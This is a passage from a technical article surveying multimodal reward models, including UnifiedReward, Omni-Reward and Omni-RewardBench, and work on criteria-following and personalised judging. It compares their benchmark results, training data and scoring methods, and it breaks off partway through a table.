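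The overall VL-RewardBench figures need some caution because they don't match the accuracies reported for each category. The LLaVA-based model scored 60.6% on general requests, 78.4% on hallucination and 60.5% on reasoning. Weighting these scores by the number of pairs in each category gives an overall accuracy of about 71%, not the reported 66.1%. The same calculation gives the 3B Qwen model about 65% instead of the reported 72.8%, which would put it behind the LLaVA-based model. The general and hallucination figures for the Qwen models may be in the wrong columns. Swapping them gives the 3B model 74.8%, much closer to its reported total, but would not explain the mismatch for the LLaVA-based model.

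The category average is safer, since it stays the same if two categories' scores are swapped. By that measure, the 7B Qwen model leads the LLaVA-based one by 8.9 points, and moving from 7B to 32B adds another 3.9. The newer base model still helps, but probably by less than the gap in overall scores.

For LLaVA-OneVision, training on the 236,000 examples mattered much more than changing the base model would have. The training raised accuracy by 17.7 points on generated images and 25.8 points on generated videos, both from close to chance. Its effect on the Qwen models is harder to know because the developers give no scores for them before training. These models probably started from a higher level. In the LLaVA-Critic-R1 experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before further training, already averaged 61.3 on two benchmarks of judging text answers.

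A five-point gain from the base model is larger than many of the gaps between competing reward models. On GenAI-Bench, the LLaVA-based UnifiedReward beat the best specialist model its developers tested by 2.5 points on images and 3.9 on videos. If two reward models have different bases, a lead of that size could come from the base rather than from the data or the method, so a fair test of unified training has to keep the base model fixed.

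### Version 2.0 and its descendants

The developers released UnifiedReward 2.0 in September 2025, in sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face, it can give generated images and videos separate scores for alignment (how well they match the prompt), coherence and style. When it scores a single video, coherence includes physics. It can also compare two outputs and give each its own scores, which combines pairwise and pointwise judging.

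Separate scores make it easier to see why one image did worse than another, even without a written explanation. They also give generated images and videos a more consistent set of measures than the mix in the original training data. The developers trained the model to give these scores using new data, which has 337,000 rows in the Hugging Face release. The number of separate outputs may be smaller, since the VideoFeedback release has 73,000 rows for about 37,000 videos.

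Because the model writes its scores as text, a training program has to extract them before using them as rewards. In the reinforcement learning library verl-omni, *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.unified_reward* does this by searching the model's answer for the words "Alignment", "Coherence" and "Style". By default, it uses a version of UnifiedReward 2.0 with 2 billion parameters. A small model keeps GRPO fast but is likely to judge less accurately than a large one.

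The developers released that small version in November 2025 as part of a set based on Qwen3-VL, then released a version based on Qwen3.5 in March 2026. The hosting company Featherless offers the Qwen3.5 version in two sizes, *UnifiedReward 2.0 qwen35 9b* (2026) and *UnifiedReward 2.0 qwen35 27b* (2026). Both still cover the original four tasks and can either compare outputs or score them one at a time.

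The Qwen2.5-VL results suggest that moving to a newer base is a relatively easy way to improve a reward model. But the developers announced version 2.0 on their model card without accuracy figures. Version 2.0 also came with new data, so even a higher score than the original's would not show how much the new base contributed.

The developers have also used version 2.0 as a starting point for other models. UnifiedReward-Edit judges edited images, either by comparing two edits or by scoring a single edit on how well it follows the instruction and how good it looks. Its first version, from October 2025, was trained on about 700,000 examples of image generation and editing. A later version starts from the 9B Qwen3.5 model, according to its Hugging Face card. The 4B version of UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons at length before giving a verdict, starts from a 2.0 model, according to its own card.

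In September 2026, the developers added a reward model for video systems that let the user control the camera's path through a scene. Hugging Face's *WorldReward* lists it as a separate 9B model with its own benchmark. The developers have continued to build more specialised reward models alongside the unified one. Judging text answers, edited images and camera-controlled video would probably require several sets of weights from the same family, and none of those models judges sound or 3D objects.

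## How does Omni-Reward add audio, 3D objects and image editing?

Jin and colleagues released Omni-Reward in October 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It consists of a benchmark, a training dataset and two reward models. The benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, covers everything that UnifiedReward judges and adds plain text answers, answers about sound, generated sound, 3D objects and edited images. But the training data contains no sound, 3D objects or edited images. The researchers started from a model that already accepted sound as input, trained it to judge text, images and video, and tested whether that training carried over to the three missing types.

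### Nine judging tasks

Each of Omni-RewardBench's 3,725 entries has a label marking which output better meets the entry's criterion, or marking a tie. The prompts come from existing datasets.

| Output to judge | Entries | Source of the prompts | Models that produced the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 417 | RMB, RPR | 15 |
| Answers about images | 528 | MIA-Bench, VLFeedback | 19 |
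| Answers about videos | 443 | VCGBench-Diverse | 4 |
| Answers about sound | 357 | OpenAQA | 2 |
| Generated images | 509 | HPDv2, Rapidata | 27 |
| Generated videos | 529 | GenAI-Bench | 8 |
| Generated sound | 411 | Audio-alpaca | 1 |
| 3D objects | 302 | 3DRewardDB | 1 |
| Edited images | 229 | GenAI-Bench | 10 |

The model counts come from the paper's lists of named models. Its main text gives different totals for text answers, answers about images and answers about sound.

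In one of Jin and colleagues' sound examples, the prompt describes a woman speaking, followed by a dog barking and whimpering. The reward model has to check that both sounds are present and, under one of the criteria, that the woman speaks clearly. For image editing, the model also has to compare each result with the original picture. In an example where the instruction is to replace a coffee with a beer, one edit is better at putting a beer where the coffee was, but the other better preserves a small cake in the corner.

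Omni-Reward renders each 3D object from several viewpoints and gives the reward model these pictures instead of a 3D file, so any model that accepts images can judge the object.

Three of the researchers, all PhD students in computer science, labelled every entry. They removed 23% of the entries because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they could not agree on the better output. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing disputed entries makes the labels more reliable but also removes some of the hardest judgments, so a reward model may do worse on unfiltered outputs.

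The benchmark also has fewer pairs of outputs than its 3,725 entries, because the annotators usually wrote several criteria for each pair. They wrote an average of 3.0 criteria for each pair of sound clips, so the 411 audio entries probably cover about 137 pairs. For 3D objects the average was 4.2 criteria per pair, so the 302 entries probably cover about 72 pairs.

All the generated sound comes from one system, Tango, and all the 3D objects come from another, MVDream. A high audio score shows that a reward model can tell Tango's better clips from its worse ones, but the model may not do as well with another generator. VideoScore, for example, fell to chance level on videos from newer systems.

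An earlier project, AlignAnything, had already covered every task in the table except image editing, with 20,000 examples. Jin and colleagues credit it as an influence but say their benchmark has a different purpose. Omni-RewardBench evaluates reward models, while AlignAnything evaluates the systems whose outputs such models judge.

### Training data without sound

The training dataset, Omni-RewardData, contains about 317,000 pairs. Of these, 248,000 record general preferences and come from seven existing datasets.

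| Output to judge | Dataset | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Skywork-Reward-Preference | 50,000 |
| Answers about images | RLAIF-V | 83,124 |
| Answers about images | OmniAlign-V-DPO | 50,000 |
| Generated images | HPDv2 | 50,000 |
| Generated images | EvalMuse | 2,944 |
| Generated videos | VideoDPO | 10,000 |
| Generated videos | VisionRewardDB-Video | 1,795 |

More than half of these pairs compare answers about images, and less than 5% compare generated videos. People labelled the generated images. RLAIF-V uses feedback from AI models and VideoDPO uses an automatic scoring system, so at least 38% of the general preferences do not come directly from people.

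The other 69,000 pairs each come with a written criterion, and they cover only text answers, answers about images, and generated images. The training data therefore lacks five of the benchmark's nine tasks: answers about videos, answers about sound, generated sound, 3D objects, and edited images.

### From a sound clip to a score

Omni-RewardModel-BT is a scalar reward model built on MiniCPM-o-2.6, a general model that accepts text, images, video and sound. MiniCPM-o-2.6's vision and audio encoders convert images and sound into lists of numbers, which a language decoder processes together with the text. Omni-Reward adds the scoring layer, or value head.

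Omni-Reward froze both encoders and trained only the decoder and the value head. It used the Bradley-Terry loss and made two passes through the data on four A100 GPUs. If there is a criterion, the model receives it as a system message, which is an instruction placed before the prompt.

What the model learns from images could plausibly transfer to sound because the same decoder handles every kind of input. For example, it might learn from pairs of images to lower the score when the prompt mentions a dog and the picture doesn't contain one. If it represents a bark and a picture of a dog in related ways, it may also lower the score of a clip without barking for the same prompt. But the frozen audio encoder cannot learn to detect faults it didn't already detect, such as a faint hiss, and the training data contains no information about which sounds people like.

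The generative model, Omni-RewardModel-R1, writes out its reasoning before choosing an output. Jin and colleagues based it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and report no audio results for it.

### Accuracy on tasks missing from the training data

The table below compares MiniCPM-o-2.6 with Omni-RewardModel-BT on the five missing tasks.

| Output to judge | With ties: base | With ties: trained | Without ties: base | Without ties: trained |
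|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about videos | 60.95% | 68.85% | 71.58% | 79.47% |
| Answers about sound | 60.50% | 70.59% | 69.76% | 75.45% |
| Generated sound | 21.90% | 63.99% | 54.80% | 66.41% |
| 3D objects | 37.09% | 67.88% | 54.92% | 77.65% |
| Edited images | 39.30% | 58.95% | 48.79% | 65.70% |

Accuracy rose on all five tasks in both settings, so the training carried over to some extent. However, some of the improvement may come from a change in how the model judges rather than from the preference data. The base model writes a critique of both outputs and then chooses one, while the trained model scores each output separately.

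Accuracy with ties rose most for generated sound, by 42 points. The base model's score of 21.90% is suspiciously low, because choosing at random between the first clip, the second clip and a tie would give about 33%.

This is probably because the base model said "tie" too often. The reported percentages imply that only 15 of the 411 entries are ties, so a judge that always answered "tie" would score less than 4%. When the base model had to choose a winner, it was right on 217 of the 396 untied entries. When it could also answer "tie", it was right on only 90 of all 411, so it lost at least 127 of those correct answers.

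Omni-RewardModel-BT doesn't have this problem, because the researchers chose the tie threshold that gave it the highest accuracy on the test itself. For generated sound, the percentages imply 263 correct answers both with and without ties, so the model would get the same result by never declaring a tie. Random guessing without ever declaring a tie would score about 48%, which is a better baseline for the model's 63.99% than 33%.

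Without ties, accuracy on generated sound rose by only 11.6 points, just over a quarter of the gain with ties. That is 46 more correct answers out of 396. Many of these entries share clips, so the result is less certain than it would be with 396 separate pairs. The trained model still chose the wrong clip about a third of the time.

Including ties also inflates the overall gain. Jin and colleagues report a 20% improvement over the base model, which roughly matches the 18.7-point rise in accuracy across all nine tasks when ties are included, from 46.67% to 65.36%. Without ties, accuracy rose 11.5 points, from 62.18% to 73.68%.

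The gains for 3D objects and edited images depend less on ties. Without ties, accuracy rose by 22.7 points on 3D objects and by 16.9 points on edited images, where the base model had done no better than chance. But both tasks involve judging pictures, and training on only the generated images and videos gave 77.27% on 3D objects, almost the same as training on everything. The 3D result therefore mostly shows that a model trained on one kind of picture can judge another. The results for sound are a better test of transfer to a new modality, and the gains there are smaller, at 11.6 points for generated sound and 5.7 points for answers about sound.

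### Modality imbalance

Jin and colleagues tested 35 existing models to measure modality imbalance. Accuracy varied greatly between tasks and was especially low on generated sound, 3D objects and edited images.

Only six of the 35 models accept sound, so averages across all the models cover different groups of models on different tasks. The table below uses only those six and averages their results without ties. The open models are Phi-4-Multimodal, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiniCPM-o-2.6. The proprietary ones are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an audio version of GPT-4o for the two sound tasks.

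| Output to judge | Three open models | Three proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| Answers about sound | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| Generated images | 56.7% | 70.5% |
| Edited images | 50.7% | 73.1% |
| 3D objects | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| Generated sound | 53.5% | 51.6% |

The proprietary models judged 3D objects and edited images better than generated images, even though they weren't built as reward models for those tasks. So the imbalance in these two tasks seems to be mainly a weakness of the smaller open models, and better base models may remove it without new preference data.

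On generated sound, however, both groups were close to chance. The annotators could usually hear which clip met the criterion better, even though both clips came from Tango. They called fewer than 4% of these entries ties, compared with about 13% for 3D objects, which also come from a single generator. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

### Training on sound directly

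Another approach is to include sound in the training data. In *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a reward model without human labels from about 41,000 pairs of answers: 17,000 about images, 12,200 about videos and 11,800 about sound.

To make each pair, the researchers gave the same question to a stronger model and a weaker one, such as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and its 3B version for sound. They then had GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro judge the answers instead of assuming that the stronger model's was better. Each judge scored both answers, chose one, and explained the choice in terms of fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. The researchers combined the two judges' decisions and filtered out unreliable pairs.

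Omni-RRM learns to write a comparison under the same five headings and then name the better answer. Its developers first trained it to reproduce the written comparisons, then used GRPO to improve its choices between answers of similar quality. They define a pair as hard if the two answers' combined scores differ by less than two points, and about a quarter of the audio pairs are hard.

Kong and colleagues report 66.8% accuracy on Audio-HH-RLHF, a sound benchmark, and 80.2% on ShareGPT-V, a video benchmark. They also report that training on all three kinds of input worked best, and that removing any one lowered accuracy on the others too. That would support using one reward model for several modalities, particularly for sound, where preference data is scarce.

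Omni-RRM judges only text, so it is unified across modalities but not across understanding and generation. It can compare two descriptions of a barking dog, but it was not trained to choose between two generated clips of barking. Its 66.8% is not comparable with Omni-RewardModel-BT's 75.45% on answers about sound, because the tests are different.

### Sound and pictures together

In Omni-RewardBench, the sound clips come without pictures. A reward model for videos with soundtracks has a further problem, because it can often guess the sound from the picture. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied this in models that answer questions about clips. They took two clips with different answers to the same question and swapped the soundtracks, so that a cello might be visible while a trumpet plays. They then measured how much the sound and the picture each changed the model's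 preference between the two answers:

$$S = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A| + |E_V|}$$

*E*A is the effect of changing the sound, and *E*V is the effect of changing the picture. For a question about sound, *S* should be 0. MiniCPM-o-2.6, the base model for Omni-RewardModel-BT, had an *S* of about 0.55, so the picture influenced its answers about sound at least as much as the sound did. Ma and Lin did not test Omni-RewardModel-BT itself, and its preference training could have changed the picture's influence.

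A judge can also favour pictures over sound even when the reward formula weights them equally. Ma and Lin used GRPO to train a model that describes a clip before answering a question about it. A second model, the judge, scored the visual and audio parts of each description separately. The two scores had equal weight in the reward, but the judge awarded the visual score about three times as often as the audio score. After 1,000 training steps, the picture influenced the trained model's answers about sound more than before, while the sound's influence had not changed.

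Training without the judge, using rewards only for correct answers and the right layout, also increased the picture's influence about twice as much as the sound's, so the judge was not the only cause. A model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether it recognises a cello from the picture or the sound.

Ma and Lin got better results by training on the swapped clips and taking the correct answer from the soundtrack whenever the question was about sound. This cut *S* by about half in MiniCPM-o-2.6. They changed only its language component, the same part that Jin and colleagues trained. A model can therefore learn to rely more on sound, even with a frozen audio encoder, if its training examples require it.

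## Can a reward model follow criteria that a user writes?

Reward models can follow written criteria to some extent, but often fall back on their general preferences when the two conflict. Omni-Reward tries to prevent this by adding a written criterion to some of its training pairs, so the model can learn to judge the same two outputs by different standards.

One entry in Omni-RewardBench contains two portraits of an owl-like character. The prompt asked for high detail and dramatic lighting, but the criterion is whether the face is balanced and symmetrical. The annotators chose the second portrait by that criterion. Someone who cared most about dramatic lighting might have chosen the first.

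GPT-4o chose the first portrait even though it had the criterion. It may have misjudged the symmetry. The reason for its mistake is clearer in the image editing example, where a beer should replace a coffee. To follow a criterion, a model has to set aside qualities it would otherwise reward, and GPT-4o didn't do this. The criterion is only whether a recognisable beer is now in the coffee's place. GPT-4o judged that both edits met it, then chose the one that left the rest of the picture more intact. The annotators chose the other edit.

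### How a criterion changes the score

An ordinary scalar reward model computes a score *r*(*x*, *y*) from the prompt *x* and the output *y*. Omni-RewardModel-BT also takes the criterion *c*, as a system message, and computes *r*(*c*, *x*, *y*). The Bradley-Terry loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(c, x, y_w) - r(c, x, y_l)\big)$$

where *y*w is the output that better meets the criterion and *y*l is the other one.

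Suppose half the annotators judge the owls by symmetry and prefer the second portrait, and the other half judge by lighting and prefer the first. Without *c*, the model gets contradictory labels for identical inputs. It minimises its loss by giving both portraits the same score, which predicts a probability of 0.5 for each and leaves an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding *c* makes the inputs different, so the model can favour the second portrait for symmetry and the first for lighting, and the loss can approach zero.

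A reward model learns to follow a user's criteria only if it can't predict the training labels without them. If every criterion favoured the output that most people liked, the model could ignore the criteria and still have a low loss.

### Writing criteria for training

Jin and colleagues made their 69,000 training pairs, each with a criterion, without collecting new human labels. They took pairs of outputs from existing datasets and had GPT-4o write a criterion that favoured one output and label which one. Three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, then checked that the label matched the criterion. About 24,000 of the pairs contain text answers, 28,000 contain answers about images and 17,000 contain generated images.

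GPT-4o could write a criterion that favoured either output, including the one that had lost in the original dataset. Examples that reverse the original preference are the most useful, because a model that relies on general preferences will get them wrong. Jin and colleagues do not report how many there are.

They argue that checking a label is easier than writing a criterion, so the three checkers should catch many of GPT-4o's mistakes. But the checkers are less likely to catch mistakes that they would make themselves. GPT-4o is also given both outputs before it writes a criterion, so it can pick a difference that it can easily detect, whereas a user may care about one that is harder to detect.

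### The people behind the benchmark's criteria

A human annotator looked at a prompt and two outputs, then wrote one or more criteria for the benchmark, each a full sentence describing a specific way to compare the outputs. For each criterion, all three annotators independently marked one output as better or the two as equal.

Annotators often disagreed even with a written criterion, so they dropped 15% of the entries. Their agreement was about as high as in VL-RewardBench, whose pairs have no written criteria, although the tasks and the measures of agreement differ.

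Jin and colleagues argue that explicit criteria leave less room for cultural and personal differences between annotators. That is plausible for the symmetry of a face but less so for whether a poem is vivid. Explicit criteria also aren't necessarily representative. Three computer science students may not think of what an illustrator or a blind person who relies on image descriptions would ask for.

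The annotators also wrote their criteria after seeing the outputs, while users usually say what they want beforehand. A real request may be vague, combine several requirements or give no reason to prefer either output. The benchmark leaves out many such requests, so its scores probably overstate how well models would handle them.

### Training without criteria

To see whether the 69,000 pairs helped, Jin and colleagues trained another version of Omni-RewardModel-BT on only the 248,000 general preferences. Both versions received the benchmark's criteria during testing. The table shows accuracy with ties.

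| Output to judge | Base model | Trained without criteria | Trained with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 61.39% | 54.92% | 75.30% |
| Answers about images | 51.89% | 49.80% | 60.23% |
| Answers about videos | 60.95% | 64.79% | 68.85% |
| Answers about sound | 60.50% | 55.74% | 70.59% |
| Generated images | 47.35% | 59.14% | 58.35% |
| Generated videos | 39.70% | 61.06% | 64.08% |
| Generated sound | 21.90% | 64.00% | 63.99% |
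| 3D objects | 37.09% | 64.90% | 67.88% |
| Edited images | 39.30% | 53.71% | 58.95% |
| Average | 46.67% | 58.67% | 65.36% |

Leaving out the criteria lowered average accuracy by 6.7 points. The average loss was 12.4 points on the four tasks with text outputs but only 2.1 points on the five generation tasks. Accuracy fell by 20.4 points on text answers and rose by 0.8 points on generated images, where the gain amounts to four entries out of 509. Ties do not explain the pattern, because excluding them increased the loss on text answers to 23.5 points.

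On three of the text-output tasks, the version trained without criteria did worse than the base model, MiniCPM-o-2.6. The base model can already follow instructions, and training on general preferences seems to have weakened that ability. This may be because the model never needed a criterion in the system message during this training, so it did not learn to use one when scoring.

Removing the criteria also removed 22% of the training pairs, but the smaller training set cannot be the main reason for the loss on text. Jin and colleagues trained a third version on text data alone, which is about 74,000 pairs if it includes the ones with criteria. It scored 74.30% on text answers, almost as much as the full model and far more than the version trained on 248,000 general preferences. A cleaner test would replace the 69,000 pairs that have criteria with the same number of ordinary pairs, but Jin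 and colleagues do not report one.

The text-only version also scored 69.75% on answers about sound, but only 45.38% on generated images, slightly below the base model. Training only on generated images and videos raised accuracy on generated images to 58.93% but lowered it on text answers to 52.28%. Learning to judge text by a criterion therefore seems to help with judging other text outputs but not generated images.

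Criteria may matter less for generated images because the benchmark's image criteria mostly agree with general taste. The specialist HPSv2, which applies the same standard regardless of the criteria, has the highest accuracy on generated images of any model in the comparison. Without ties, it reaches 73.70%, compared with 67.12% for Omni-RewardModel-BT. A high score on generated images is therefore weak evidence that a model follows criteria.

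A similar overlap may exist in text-only judging. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers with and without five written criteria. Removing the criteria changed the order only of answers that were close in quality.

### When the criterion and the model's preference conflict

A better test uses cases where the criterion favors a different output from the one the model would choose without it. Jin and colleagues first asked GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between outputs without a criterion. They then split the benchmark into entries where this choice matched the human label and entries where it did not, and tested both models again with the criteria. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 26.32 points lower on the entries that had not matched than on those that had, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.50 points lower.

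A model that ignored the criteria would make the same choices with and without them. It would be right on all the matching entries and wrong on all the conflicting ones, so the gap would be 100 points. The actual gaps of 18.50 and 26.32 suggest that the criteria changed many verdicts. The model's default preferences don't explain all of the remaining gap. If a model fails to detect that a sword's handle is broken, it may choose wrongly with or without a criterion about the handle, and the entry then counts as a conflict.

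Both models date from 2024. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark that covers 25 models, including GPT-5 and two of the reward models from earlier sections. Xiong also led the work on LLaVA-Critic. Each model judges the same two answers about an image under several criteria, one at a time. In 315 of the 425 prompts, people preferred one answer under one criterion and the other answer under another.

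For open-ended questions, the five possible criteria are completeness, visual detail, factual accuracy, creativity and clarity. Nine computer science PhD students labelled the answers, with three students assigned to each prompt. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.718 on open-ended questions and 0.805 on reasoning questions.

The table shows results for the open-ended questions. The middle column gives the share of conflicting prompts on which a judge changed its verdict between two criteria that divided the human annotators. The last column gives the share of conflicting pairs of criteria for which the judge got both verdicts right.

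| Judge | Average accuracy | Changed its verdict | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.39% | 36.14% | 17.28% |
| UnifiedReward-7B (Qwen2.5-VL) | 55.17% | 16.50% | 8.38% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 50.61% | 37.86% | 12.77% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 45.69% | 43.20% | 14.17% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 63.37% | 65.53% | 39.52% |
| GPT-5 | 68.51% | 62.62% | 38.52% |
| GPT-4o | 69.57% | 66.02% | 44.91% |
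| o4-mini | 69.67% | 64.56% | 43.11% |

UnifiedReward changed its verdict on only 34 of the 206 conflicting prompts, less than half as often as the Qwen model it starts from. The difference was larger on reasoning questions, where UnifiedReward changed its verdict on 22% of conflicting prompts and Qwen on 66%. UnifiedReward's average accuracy was slightly higher than Qwen's, so the problem would not show in accuracy alone.

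A judge can change its verdict by chance. One that flipped a coin for each criterion would do so on at least half the prompts and get both verdicts right 25% of the time. The first four models in the table fall below both figures because they so often stick to one answer. GPT-4o does much better than a coin, but still gets at least one verdict wrong in more than half the conflicts.

Xiong and colleagues attribute this inflexibility to training on overall preferences with too few kinds of instruction. UnifiedReward's results fit that explanation, but LLaVA-Critic changed its verdict slightly more often than its base model, so training a judge doesn't always make it less flexible. A model doesn't need to be large either, since MiMo-VL, with seven billion parameters, handled conflicts about as well as GPT-5.

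These scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers, because the researchers discarded pairs on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed about overall quality, and mostly kept prompts with conflicts. They also wrote the criteria in advance and tested only text answers, so Multi-Crit does not measure how judges respond to a user's own request about a generated image. Multi-Crit does not include Omni-RewardModel-BT, and Jin and colleagues report their conflict test only for the two general-purpose models, so it is unclear how well training on written criteria works when a criterion conflicts with the reward model's general preferences.

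### Inferring criteria from earlier choices

Many people find it easier to pick an image than to explain what they like about it. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025; ECCV 2026) introduces PIGReward, which infers a person's criteria from their earlier choices. It takes a new pair of images with their prompt, plus a few earlier pairs that show which image the person preferred.

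The method uses two models, both based on Qwen2-VL-7B. The first writes an explanation for each of the person's earlier choices. The second reads these explanations, generates criteria that seem to matter to the person, scores both new images on each criterion and adds up the scores. In an example that Lee and colleagues give on Hugging Face, the first image wins with 23 points (8 for composition, 6 for lighting and 9 for detail), while the second gets 21 (6, 8 and 7).

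The researchers trained the first model with DPO. For each pair of images in a general preference dataset, the model wrote one explanation for the real choice and one for the opposite choice, and training favoured the explanation for the real choice. They trained the second model on about 4,000 examples of reasoning by GPT-4o, after removing any that predicted the wrong image or added up the scores incorrectly. PIGReward needs no further training for a new user.

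To test it, they built PIGBench, which contains 75 people's rankings of images. Each person ranked between 5 and 15 sets of four images, made from short prompts that leave many details unspecified. The table compares PIGReward with other judges on PIGBench and three existing datasets, excluding ties. All the judges except UnifiedReward were also given the person's earlier choices.

| Judge | Pick-a-Pic | PIP | PASTA | PIGBench |
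|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 48.46% | 37.41% | 69.86% | 67.92% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.52% | 49.95% | 50.34% | 54.72% |
| GPT-4o | 46.70% | 76.54% | 68.80% | 68.29% |
| PIGReward | 62.14% | 78.59% | 74.43% | 85.85% |

PIGReward did best on all four tests, but its lead varies greatly. It beat its base model by 31 points on PIGBench but by only 0.6 on Pick-a-Pic. The researchers removed image sets from PIGBench that people seemed unlikely to disagree about, which gives a personalised model more room to help. They say that Pick-a-Pic shows little variation between users. PIGBench also seems to be small, since the percentages for PIGReward and UnifiedReward correspond to 91 and 72 correct answers out of 106.

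Some of the other baseline scores look unreliable. HPSv2 scores 6.65% on Pick-a-Pic without ties, far below chance, so the researchers may have scored it incorrectly. PIGReward's lead over these baselines is therefore weaker evidence than its lead over GPT-4o or its own base model.

Both training stages seem to matter. With ties, PIGReward scored 84.91% on PIGBench, compared with 70.83% when only the first model was trained and 58.49% when only the second was. Accuracy also rose steadily as the number of earlier choices increased from one to eight. The researchers then used PIGReward to train a model that rewrites prompts for each person, and PIGBench's annotators preferred the resulting images to those from the original prompts.

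Other attempts to predict individual taste have achieved smaller gains or used easier tests. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), a personalised model predicted people's choices with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which applies one standard to everyone. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) reports about 90% accuracy, but for simulated users whose preferences are weighted sums of the same reward signals the method combines. Real people's preferences probably don't fit such a formula as closely.

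In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026), "personalized" means that the model, UnifiedReward-Flex, adapts its criteria to the prompt and the images rather than to a particular person.

### Obeying a request or predicting a taste

A model can be good at following a stated criterion but not at predicting someone's taste, or the reverse. Several annotators can label the same entry for facial symmetry because anyone can check it, but a label for which image a person likes has to come from that person.

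A user's earlier choices can also have more than one explanation. If someone always picks portraits that are both symmetrical and dramatically lit, we can't tell which quality matters to them. PIGReward at least writes out the criteria it infers, so a user could spot a wrong one.

A person's needs can also differ from their taste. An illustrator who loves dark, dramatic pictures may need a bright one for a children's book. In the Hugging Face example, someone who asked for the best lighting should get the second image, but PIGReward gives the first a higher total. Its second model takes the explanations of earlier choices as ordinary text, so a user could add a direct request to them. But Lee and colleagues trained it to infer preferences from past choices, and they do not test whether a new instruction would take priority over those preferences.

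## Does the model judge better by comparing outputs, and by reasoning first?

General-purpose models judge much more accurately when they compare two outputs than when they score each separately. Reward models trained to give scores seem to have less trouble with this. Writing out reasons before the verdict makes a smaller difference. UnifiedReward-Think, a version of UnifiedReward that reasons at length, does only about a point better when it reasons first than when it answers directly, and it keeps most of its improvement without the reasoning.

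### Comparing or scoring separately

Jin and colleagues had six general-purpose models judge outputs in Omni-RewardBench, using both pairwise ranking and pointwise scoring. In pointwise scoring, the output with the higher score counted as the model's choice.

| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.61% | 66.61% | 29.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.62% | 61.58% | 17.96 |
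| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.52% | 69.36% | 19.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.98% | 69.21% | 18.23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.05% | 69.58% | 19.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.30% | 71.60% | 18.30 |

Each pairwise figure equals the average of a model's accuracy with ties and its accuracy without ties on the seven tasks that don't involve sound. If the pointwise figures use the same average, random guessing would score about 42%, and Gemma-3-4B did worse than that.

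Jin and colleagues do not explain the gap, but equal scores are a likely cause. Suppose a model gives whole-number scores out of 10, and both outputs get the same score in 30% of pairs. Accuracy without ties counts those pairs as wrong, because equal scores don't identify a winner. If the model is right about 75% of the other pairs, its accuracy without ties is only 0.7 × 0.75, or 52.5%. Equal scores also lower accuracy with ties, since people preferred one output in most pairs.

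Comparing outputs is also easier than scoring them. A model comparing two portraits only has to determine which face is more symmetrical. To score them separately, it has to turn each face's symmetry into a number and apply the same standard both times.

A model trained to score outputs need not have these problems. For example, a scalar model rarely gives two outputs the same score. Omni-RewardModel-BT scores outputs separately, yet it would get about 69.6% on the measure in the table, close to what GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash get by comparing them. Its tie threshold was chosen on the test data, which raises this figure. But the model also averages 74.5% on the seven tasks without ties, where the threshold has no effect, compared with 76.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it compares outputs.

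### Judging several outputs at once

The number of calls needed to compare every pair of outputs grows quickly, from 6 for 4 outputs to 120 for 16. When the outputs are answers about a video, the judge has to process the same video in every call.

Giving the judge all the outputs at once and asking for the best one takes fewer calls than comparing them in pairs. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sets of four text answers that people had ranked. GPT-5 picked the best answer about an image 87.5% of the time in one call and 87.1% of the time with six pairwise comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well both ways. But with a single call, InternVL3-78B fell from 65.0% to 52.1%, and R1-Reward, a reward model that normally reasons about two answers at a time, fell from 58.8% to 40.0%. A judge trained on pairs may therefore be less accurate with larger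 groups.

Yang and colleagues also built a scalar reward model that scores a whole group in one pass. Its input is the question, the image or video, and all the answers in a row, with a special token between them. The model takes the hidden state at the last token of each answer, and a small two-layer network turns it into a score. Training then raises the best answer's score relative to the others:

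$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

For example, if the best answer scores 1.2 and the other three score 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, the model gives the best answer a probability of about 0.51, and the loss is about 0.67. With two answers, this loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

Each answer's score can take earlier answers into account but not later ones, because the model processes text from left to right. The model therefore scores the first answer without any comparison and can compare only the last with all the others. The researchers shuffled the answers during training so that the model would not learn to favour a position, but it still has more answers to compare with when it scores the later ones.

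One experiment tested whether joint scoring improves accuracy by training two base models to score answers jointly and separately, using the same 73,000 examples. The table shows results for four of the six benchmarks, two with pairs of answers and two with groups of four.

| Base model and scoring | VL-RewardBench (pairs) | VideoRewardBench (pairs) | Best of four, images | Best of four, videos | Average of all six |
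|---|---|---|---|---|---|
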